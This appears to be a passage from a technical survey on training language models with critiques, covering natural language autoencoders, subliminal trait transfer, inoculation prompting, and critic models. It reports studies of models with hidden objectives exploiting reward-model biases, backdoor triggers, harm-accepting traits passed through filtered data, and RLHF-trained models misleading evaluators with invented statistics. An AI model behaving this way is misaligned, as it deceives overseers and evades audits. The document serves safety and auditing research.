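Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, do not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two models. The verbaliser describes an activation in a few short passages. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ closer to the original activation h, and the usual measure of success is

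fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 and later penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

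An NLA helped to trace one behaviour back to training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In the Russian case, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker before the message contained any plausible sign of it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in its original language.

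They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective as Kocher and colleagues' Llama model. Investigators with an NLA could discover that the model was knowingly exploiting biases of reward models, even without access to its training data. However, they did not find significantly more individual biases with the NLA than without it. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from NLAs for a later layer mentioned only particular biases.

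These NLAs described one activation at a time. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested whether NLAs can also describe the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026). They first checked that the descriptions reflect the addition and subtraction of activations. When they combined activations as in "king − man + woman", 80 to 87% of the descriptions included the expected word, in this case "queen". An NLA made for one model usually still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, but it failed on a version trained on trillions of further tokens, mostly code.

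The researchers then compared four ways of investigating three Qwen models that had trained on harmful advice. The table gives average grades out of 5:

| Subject of the advice | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Up to 5 prompts, no internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
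| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than prompting alone, but on average worse than the lens, which needs no trained verbaliser. The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with the type of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The investigator then mistook the type of text for the main change. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the comparison used only three fine-tuned models, all from the same base model.

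Further training on activation differences made the NLAs better at naming secret words. For one Qwen model, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on fine-tuned versions held out from this training. But the training rewarded naming the word, and the descriptions became less likely to mention hints or secrecy, which were also part of the learned change.

### When the verbaliser confabulates

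A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can confabulate just as a critic can. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims. A judge model compared each claim with the text that had produced the activation. For every NLA, the judge found that the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. For example, when a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA invented several others.

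The same descriptions were still informative enough that a model that read only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support can also be right about the model. After Claude Opus 4.6 read a line about someone grabbing a carrot, its NLA mentioned a rabbit, and the model did go on to rhyme with "rabbit". The 75% figure therefore measures errors about the text, and NLAs may be wrong about a model's own processing more or less often.

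Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made an NLA's claims more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method only helps with claims that a judge can verify from the text, and a judge usually can't verify a claim about how a generator adds fractions that way.

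#### Planting a known change

Researchers can change a model in a known way and check whether the verbaliser reports the change, as Goel and colleagues did. But they often know what they put into the training data but not what the model learned from it. Most of the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a mixture of harmful advice and chat did not become broadly harmful, so it was unclear whether even a perfect verbaliser could have scored more than 2 out of 5.

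Graders in these studies also usually compare a description with what the training was meant to teach. A verbaliser that reported "common denominators", the intended lesson, would therefore get a good grade even if the generator had learned the shortcut instead. That grading would repeat the mistake of treating the critique as a record of learning. To avoid this, researchers have to first confirm from the model's behaviour that it learned the planted change. Goel and colleagues checked whether the secret code brought out the hidden topic, and found that it did only some of the time.

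#### Reconstructing the activation

Reconstruction needs no planted change. But Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is true. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "works in twelfths" always and only when the generator worked in 24ths. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbaliser, so it could learn which activation goes with this phrase and recover that activation perfectly, even though the description is false.

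Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but translation would preserve a false claim about twelfths. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that training compares each reconstruction with only one activation. The description therefore does not have to rule out rival accounts of that activation.

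Lek and colleagues found that better reconstruction can come with more confabulation. In the NLAs they trained for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs.

Lek and colleagues also show mathematically that reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. For example, four equally likely activations of length 1 might point north, south, east and west. A description that narrows them down to east and west is informative, but those two average to zero, as do all four. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore has the same expected squared error with or without the description, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for providing it. Lek and colleagues proposed a reconstructor that models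 the whole range of activations compatible with a description, which limited the growth of confabulation in training.

#### Editing the description

A more direct test is to edit the description and feed the result back into the model. For the carrot poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and adjusted the related words. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the model no longer wrote "rabbit" and produced the intended new rhyme about half the time.

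In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, which made it give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the model's choice, but point out that the edit adds new content, which may affect the model as a written instruction would. Similarly, inserting "works in twelfths" might make a generator work in twelfths even if it had never done so.

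#### Looking for agreement between methods

Agreement between methods is most convincing when they are likely to fail in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491. NLA descriptions suggested that it was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier, and a separate analysis of the features that contributed to the output supported this. In the Russian case, the training data provided even more independent support.

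Agreement between a critic and a verbaliser is weaker evidence, because both have learned from the same kinds of text and may give the same textbook explanation. One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests has a related weakness. Qwen3-8B had to answer maths problems immediately, without written working, and an NLA described its activation just before the answer. A judge model then checked whether the description mentioned a plausible technique for that problem and answer. A verbaliser that always named the standard technique would pass, however Qwen had solved the problem.

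### Comparing a critique with an internal description

To compare a critique with a verbaliser's description, researchers would need copies of the generator from before and after training and a verbaliser that works on both. They would run both copies on the same sums, including some with larger numerators, and take the difference between the copies' activations just before the answer. The verbaliser would describe this difference without seeing the critique. A judge would then decide whether the description better fits the critique or a rival explanation, without knowing which one the generator had trained on.

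Lek and colleagues tested whether an NLA's description contains more than the general topic by comparing it with the description of a closely related text. A similar comparison could work for critiques:

score = log [P(critique | description) / P(rival | description)],

where P is the probability that the judge assigns to each explanation. If the description mentions only fractions, the judge should give both explanations 0.5, so the score is 0. If it mentions multiplying each numerator by the other denominator, the judge might give the critique 0.9 and the shortcut 0.1, for a score of log 9, or about 2.2.

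A high score would still need support from an intervention. For 2/3 + 1/4, a generator that follows the critique should represent the 8 in 8/12 internally, and changing that 8 to 6 should change the answer from 11/12 to 9/12, or 3/4. Repeating the comparison on a generator trained with a generic message instead of the critique would show whether the critique affected what the verbaliser reports.

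None of the studies of model diffing and verbalisers discussed here made such a comparison, and none of their models had trained on critiques. Bazzani and Mossing came closest by testing whether an NLA can reveal the cause of an error. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one more with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had influenced the answer. A judge model read the NLA's description of an activation at the square and decided whether Qwen had been using the square as a hint.

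The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 of the NLA's 500 training steps, but neither longer training nor a better NLA design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under different conditions. If they are right, even a perfectly truthful verbaliser would often be unable to identify what caused an error, and asking the question again without the suspected cause would remain the better test.

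## When does a generator learn something the explanation leaves out?

An auditor who knows arithmetic could think of the fraction shortcut, because it concerns the same subject as the critique. But training can also change behaviour unrelated to the subject of the training text. Even an auditor who read every critique carefully would then have no reason to look for the change.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

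Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a striking example, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
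3. They train a student, a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining continuations. The student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count how often it names the animal.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

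Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry such a preference. They found that training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a direction similar to the one in which the instruction shifts the teacher's. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The direction affects both which numbers a model writes and which animals it names, so a student that learns it from the numbers also acquires the preference.

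The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason, and a simplified version needs only one training step. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount u. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Ju, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student reduces half the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move by

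ηJᵀJu,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and u is

uᵀ(ηJᵀJu) = η‖Ju‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, even if the input has nothing to do with animals. With different starting weights, there is no such guarantee.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found some transfer without shared starting weights. They used small models with 160 million weights, whose original training they could compare exactly, and control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

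| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control run | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the original training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The student became more likely to name the teacher's animal. When the teacher and student were different models, the increase was usually small, and the largest increases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

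Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained small adapters and found that the effect was strongest at a medium adapter size. It vanished when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues got transfer when they did this with a small model. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when a system prompt told it that it was ChatGPT, as one had during training, but in only 13.0% without a system prompt. An auditor who tested it without that prompt would have seen almost nothing unusual.

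Reading the numbers would hardly help either. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, models with 160 million weights kept 40 to 92% of the transfer. Another model family kept only 5 to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, mattered more there.

### Could critiques and refined answers carry traits?

Critics write sentences and solutions, often for a generator from a different model family. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a similar situation, though without critiques. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They then trained students on these answers and tested them in scenarios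 where an AI agent has to choose between its goal and people's safety. The table shows how often the students chose safety:

| What the teacher did | Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrote the answers | Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Scored the student's own answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 28.4% |
| Scored the student's own answers | Granite-4.1-8B | 42.5% | 33.4% |

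When the teacher wrote the answers, students of both teachers did about equally well on unseen science questions, so their scores did not show the difference. Much of the signal came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have continued differently. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss narrowed the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not eliminate the gap.

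The effect was weaker with Mistral-based teachers, and Granite students of those teachers hardly differed. The researchers installed the traits deliberately, so the experiment does not show how much an ordinary critic would pass on.

Maths problems, the usual subject in research on critiques, may transfer less of a teacher's behaviour to a student than prompts on many subjects. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. A student that began as the same Llama model then wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher only scored them. On a test of medical and sports questions, the student's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2% after training with prompts on many subjects, but only to 24.5% with maths problems.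 In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, filtering out the student's harmful answers before each update did not reduce the transfer, so training data that passes a safety filter can still make a model misaligned.

None of these experiments included a critic, so any conclusion about critiques is an inference. The risk seems greatest where the generator imitates the critic model directly, as in critique fine-tuning, CGD and CriticOPD. In Critique-GRPO, a trait could reach the generator only through the rewards or through the critique's influence on the generator's own rewrites. A generator that criticises its own work has little to pick up from its critic, because the two are the same model.

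A critic might pass a habit on to a generator even when its critiques explicitly condemn that habit. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can transfer even through text whose meaning contradicts them.

### Naming a behaviour can keep it out of the weights

Text shown during training can also weaken the model's learning of the behaviour that the text names. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

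The same method worked on a more serious problem. Training on insecure code can make a model express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data largely prevented this, though the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not its errors did not prevent the hostile views, so the instruction has to describe the behaviour it is meant to block.

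Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training text. The gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, so if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.05.

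REFINER and CGD also give the generator a critique that indicates what the target will contain. If the critique calls for a common denominator and the corrected answer uses one, the generator may learn to use common denominators when a critique calls for them, and its behavior may change less without such a critique. A precise critique would then partly prevent the change it describes. This is an inference, since the inoculation studies used instructions rather than critiques. In the CGD experiment, relevant critiques led to better scores than a generic sentence, which is some evidence that any such effect is not dominant. However, those scores don't show which methods the generator used.

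A critique can't keep the generator from learning something the critique doesn't mention, such as the teacher's attitude to harm. In CriticOPD and RLTF self-distillation, the generator's loss is computed without the critique, so even a critique that states the target can't lower that loss.

#### Behaviour that returns with the text

An inoculated behaviour may return when a prompt contains text similar to the instruction used in training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on data that could make them identify as Hitler, together with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the trained models identified as Hitler without the instruction, but they did so 90% of the time with it.

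*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that after standard inoculation, users who typed the name of the unwanted trait got misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time. Replacing the name with an invented token that users cannot type reduced the rate to at most 8%. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), even a negated version of the training instruction often triggered misaligned behaviour, so the models reacted more to the token's presence than to its meaning.

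A generator trained with critiques in its context could have habits that appear only when a user's message resembles a critique. Testing it on questions alone would miss these habits, so an auditor should also test it with messages in the critic's style, including some that criticise correct answers.

### Shortcuts that come from the critiques

#### Obeying every critique

A generator could learn to obey any criticism. In CGD, the teacher writes a critique and then the refined answer that serves as the target, so a generator that always follows the critique will usually match the target.

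Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that their model avoids "blind critique obedience". They take the success of an even mixture of right and wrong first answers as evidence that it learned to judge critiques. But obedience would also work on both halves of the mixture, because the generator can keep an answer the critique approves and change one it rejects. Their case studies are better evidence, because the trained model ignored nonsensical critiques and solved the problems, while the untrained model went wrong. A plausible but mistaken critique would be a harder test.

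#### Stating an answer without deriving it

A generator can also learn to state a given answer without deriving it, which may be why CriticOPD's generator scored below ordinary distillation when its only feedback was the reference answer. When only the teacher read the answer, while scoring the generator's ordinary solutions, the average score was 0.93 points above ordinary distillation. The problem seems to arise when the generator knows the answer before it writes its solution.

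*One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a way to remove part of this shortcut. The method uses a teacher that sees the answer but not the problem to measure how strongly the answer alone favours each token, then subtracts that part from the training signal.

Student models do not always repeat the hidden text. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the share of outputs leaking that text did not increase during training. A generator can still rely on a shortcut without mentioning where it came from.

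#### Too little doubt, or too much

A teacher that has read a solution can reason with very little hesitation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that a student that imitates this reasoning may lose useful expressions of uncertainty. According to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), such training can suppress a model's habits of checking and correcting itself. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that the training can also harm reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

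Critiques may have the opposite effect, since they made the teacher in Maniparambil and colleagues' experiments express more doubt after an error. A generator could therefore become more or less hesitant depending on what its teacher read, and an auditor could not predict which from a list of algebra mistakes.

### How much of the gain is a habit of length?

Generators trained with critiques often write much longer answers. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, CGD increased a Llama model's average reasoning length from 477 to 2,110 words, and the number of problems it solved at the first attempt from one to five. The untrained model could solve eight of the problems when given sixteen attempts at each, so it could already solve some that it usually failed. Training may have taught it new mathematics, or to work for longer and make better use of what it knew. These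 figures don't show which, because length and accuracy rose together.

CriticOPD allows a better comparison. Its students wrote 10,200 tokens per answer on average, compared with 5,300 after ordinary distillation. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* compares CriticOPD with three versions whose answers were about as long:

| Training method | Median length on AIME problems (tokens) | Average score, limit of about 16,000 tokens | Average score, limit of about 32,000 tokens |
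|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 8,487 | 49.99 | 50.08 |
| Ordinary distillation on shorter training answers | 11,910 | 50.27 | 52.55 |
| CriticOPD, but the teacher scores without the feedback | 12,065 | 50.62 | 52.26 |
| CriticOPD with a generic message | 12,051 | 50.86 | 52.87 |
| CriticOPD | 12,457 | 50.32 | 54.65 |

With the higher limit, CriticOPD gained 4.57 points over ordinary distillation. The other three versions gained 2.18 to 2.79 points, and one of them, the version with shorter training answers, used no critic. About half of CriticOPD's gain could therefore come from longer answers or something else these versions share. The remaining 1.8 to 2.4 points are better evidence that the feedback itself helped.

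Even that part appears only when the generator is allowed to write very long answers. With the lower limit, CriticOPD's lead over ordinary distillation shrinks to 0.33 points, and with limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, CriticOPD does worse. The comparison also matches only the median length on one set of problems, so the versions may still differ in how often they write extremely long answers.

A developer who read the critiques would expect the generator to make fewer algebra mistakes, but the most noticeable change might be that its answers use about twice as many tokens and cost correspondingly more.

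### Forecasting what the data will teach

Some side effects can be predicted before training. Blank and colleagues tested, for each of 16 animals, whether adding the teacher's activation direction to an untrained model made it name the animal. Students later acquired more of a preference from the numbers when the direction made the untrained model name that animal more often (correlation 0.75). For four animals, adding the direction never made the model name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences.

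Tang and colleagues found that the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is easier to measure, accounted for most of this relationship in their models. But it was not enough when the teacher passed on its preference by scoring the student's text. Teachers that had learned the preference from statements at the start of documents were about as biased as those that had learned it from statements at the end, yet they passed on much less of it. We may therefore need to know the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour to forecast what it will pass on.

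A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) forecasts the effect of an instruction by measuring how strongly it brings out a behaviour in the untrained model. In one test, the training answers were playful and brief. When an instruction to be brief was present only during training, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, but learned almost none of the brevity. Developers could try measuring which habits a critique brings out before they train with it.

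All these forecasts require someone to name the trait in advance. Measuring a teacher's love of wolves will not reveal its attitude to medical advice. Even after training, testing a student only for the teacher's own trait can miss patterns of transfer to other traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

An auditor can also ask the trained model. Tan and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) on models with backdoors, meaning models that behave differently when a message contains a secret trigger. When asked, these models agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Such an answer could give an auditor a reason to search for a trigger, but it does not identify one. Goel and colleagues' adapters, which were specially trained to describe learned changes, also failed to name the secret codes in their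 experiments.

### What an auditor would miss

Suppose a company trains a generator on maths problems, using the harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B as critic and teacher, and an auditor has to decide whether the generator is safe to manage a warehouse. The critiques discuss only signs, fractions and missing cases, and almost all of them are correct. Tang and Yen's results suggest that training might also have made the generator more willing to put its goals above people's safety, and that neither the critiques nor its maths scores would reveal this. The auditor could easily conclude that training affected only mathematics.

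Someone who later noticed the problem might delete suspicious critiques, but that would not help if the trait came through the teacher's scores. Further training can make the problem worse. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned the affected Qwen student on safety data, the share of scenarios in which it chose safety fell from 31.0% to 3.5%. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised the share to 39.3%, but a student of the original, unmodified teacher reached 52.1% after the same training. Replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's during distillation also made students more careful, without a significant loss of accuracy.

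Ordinary mistakes can also lead developers to the wrong fix. If a generator answers 7/12 to 2/3 + 1/4 after hundreds of critiques about common denominators, a developer may think it needs more of those critiques. But if it has learned to divide the sum of the denominators by their product, a shortcut that works for unit fractions, it needs practice on sums with larger numerators, because more unit fractions will only reinforce the shortcut.

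The subject of the training text is also a poor guide to which side effects to test for. In an experiment by Askin and colleagues, one model wrote the training answers and another scored them. The writer had learned to give harmful summaries of sports texts, and the scorer to give harmful medical tutoring. The student model gave harmful answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring requests but only 26.5% of sports summary requests. An auditor who chose tests by studying the writer would have focused on sports summaries. For a generator trained by a method like CriticOPD, it would make more sense to test the critic model's own behaviour on many kinds of request, then repeat the tests on the generator.

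## What happens when critics are trained to give better explanations?

Developers can also train the critic, rewarding it when people like its critiques, when its critiques lead to better answers, or when it makes the same points as human experts. These rewards can make critiques more useful, but the critic only has to become more faithful if the reward depends on faithfulness.

### CriticGPT: critiques that people prefer

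OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early large critic trained on human preferences. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as a code reviewer would.
2. A critic model writes several critiques of the edited code.
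3. The contractor rates the critiques, considering whether they mention the bug, whether they invent others, and how helpful they are overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with the reward model.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of these inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own errors.

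The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, other contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave these answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT evidently found real problems, but the comparison overstates how well it did because the 24% covers only answers it objected to. In the other 76% of cases, its objection was minor, wrong or unconvincing.

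CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did as a critic, but McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust this balance by sampling 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised,

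where a larger k favours longer critiques. They did not know which balance would be best for training a generator.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their reviews were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. According to OpenAI's summary, a second contractor preferred a critique written with CriticGPT's help to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

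CriticGPT's reward depends on the error in the answer, because the raters knew about a specific bug. It can't depend on what caused the error in the generator, since a person inserted the bug in most of the training data. McAleese and colleagues did not train a generator using the critiques. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, and warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases.

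### CTRL: critiques that lead to a correct revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided human ratings altogether. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic to help a fixed generator repair its programs. The critic reads a problem and a program and writes a critique, the generator writes a revised program y, and the method runs the problem's tests. The critic's weights θ change so as to increase

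J(θ) = E[R(y)],

the average reward, where R(y) is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

CTRL uses GRPO, the standard method that Critique-GRPO extends, but to train the critic. When several critiques of the same program lead to different results, training makes the successful ones more likely.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the generator solved 7.88% of problems at the first attempt. The table shows the effect of one round of critique and revision:

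| Critic | Wrong programs put right | Right programs made wrong | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's own model, untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The percentages are shares of all programs. CTRL repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o did but broke fewer. After five rounds with CTRL, the generator solved 16.24%. CTRL also raised GPT-4o's score as a generator from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model.

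A critique can earn full reward without correctly identifying the bug. For example, advice to start again with a different algorithm earns full reward if the new program works, even if the critique gives the wrong reason for abandoning the old one. CTRL seems to encourage larger changes. Revised programs had an average similarity of 0.313 to the originals, compared with 0.482 when the untrained model criticised itself. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to recommend structural changes when a program needs them, and they may well be right, since more programs passed. But they did not score the critiques' accuracy separately, and a critic that is good at prompting rewrites could get the same result as one that diagnoses bugs well.

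CTRL has no learned change to reward, because the generator's weights stay fixed. Only the critic learns.

### EnGRICH: critiques that make the points people made

*EnGRICH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), trains a judge that compares two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Rewarding the judge only for its choice can reinforce bad reasons, so EnGRICH also rewards the critique. The training data contained 60,000 pairs of answers with known preferences, but only 12,000 had human critiques. The method uses those critiques to learn what a good critique should mention, then applies this to the other 48,000 pairs.

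A helper model first lists one to five key points for a pair of answers, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong". Another helper checks whether the judge's critique states each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, q is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge had left out the incorrect claim, q would be 4/6, or 0.67, so omitting a point lowers q less than misstating it. The judge gets a reward of 1 + λq for a right verdict, where λ sets the weight of the critique, and nothing for a wrong verdict, however good its critique.

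When all of the judge's attempts at a pair give the wrong verdict, it revises one critique while seeing the key points and their labels. If the new verdict is right, the judge is trained on the revision as if it had written it without that help. So the judge, too, learns from context that is available only during training, and what it learns may differ from the feedback it read.

Li and colleagues measured critique quality in two ways, using GPT-5.5 to compare critiques with human ones. CC-F1 is the agreement with human critiques on pairs where all the compared judges gave the right verdict. OPI is the share of right verdicts whose critiques agree with at most half of the human's core argument. The results for judges based on Gemma3-12B were:

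| Version | CC-F1 (higher is better) | OPI (lower is better) | Average verdict score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnGRICH | 19.36 | 17.14 | 70.3 |
| Without the reward for key points | 14.96 | 25.81 | 68.2 |
| Without revision after failure | 18.22 | 19.92 | 69.3 |
| Key-point writer fixed after its initial training | 16.37 | 23.02 | 66.7 |

The reward for key points improved the critiques considerably. The version without this reward wrote worse critiques than the version with the fixed key-point writer but gave better verdicts, so verdicts remain a poor guide to critique quality. Even the full method's CC-F1 is low in absolute terms, though two good human critics might also mention different points.

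Like rationale consistency, EnGRICH's score compares a judge's words with human words. A critique can therefore score well by being correct and plausible, even if it doesn't report what produced the verdict.

### What the rewards leave out

| Critic | The error in the answer | The critic's own reasons | The cause in the generator | The learned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Rewarded, through ratings by people who know the bug | Not rewarded | Not rewarded; people inserted most of the bugs | Not rewarded |
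| CTRL | Rewarded only as far as naming it helps the revision | Not rewarded | Rewarded only as far as naming it helps the revision | Not rewarded; the generator is fixed |
| EnGRICH | Rewarded, through points learned from human critiques | Not rewarded | Not rewarded | Not rewarded |

To reward a critic for accurately describing what the generator learned from a critique, developers would have to train a copy of the generator with that critique, test it on new questions and check whether the critic predicted how the answers changed. Even a short training run for each reward would be expensive. Because the critique helps to cause the change that the critic has to predict, the critic could also do well by teaching the generator something simple and predictable, such as giving 5/6 as the answer to every sum of fractions.

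### When approval becomes the target

Critics rewarded for convincing people may become convincing even when they are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated this problem in generators trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used for CriticGPT. In one task, which resembles a critic's job, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check.

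| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of "statement and statistics" the model had made up. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

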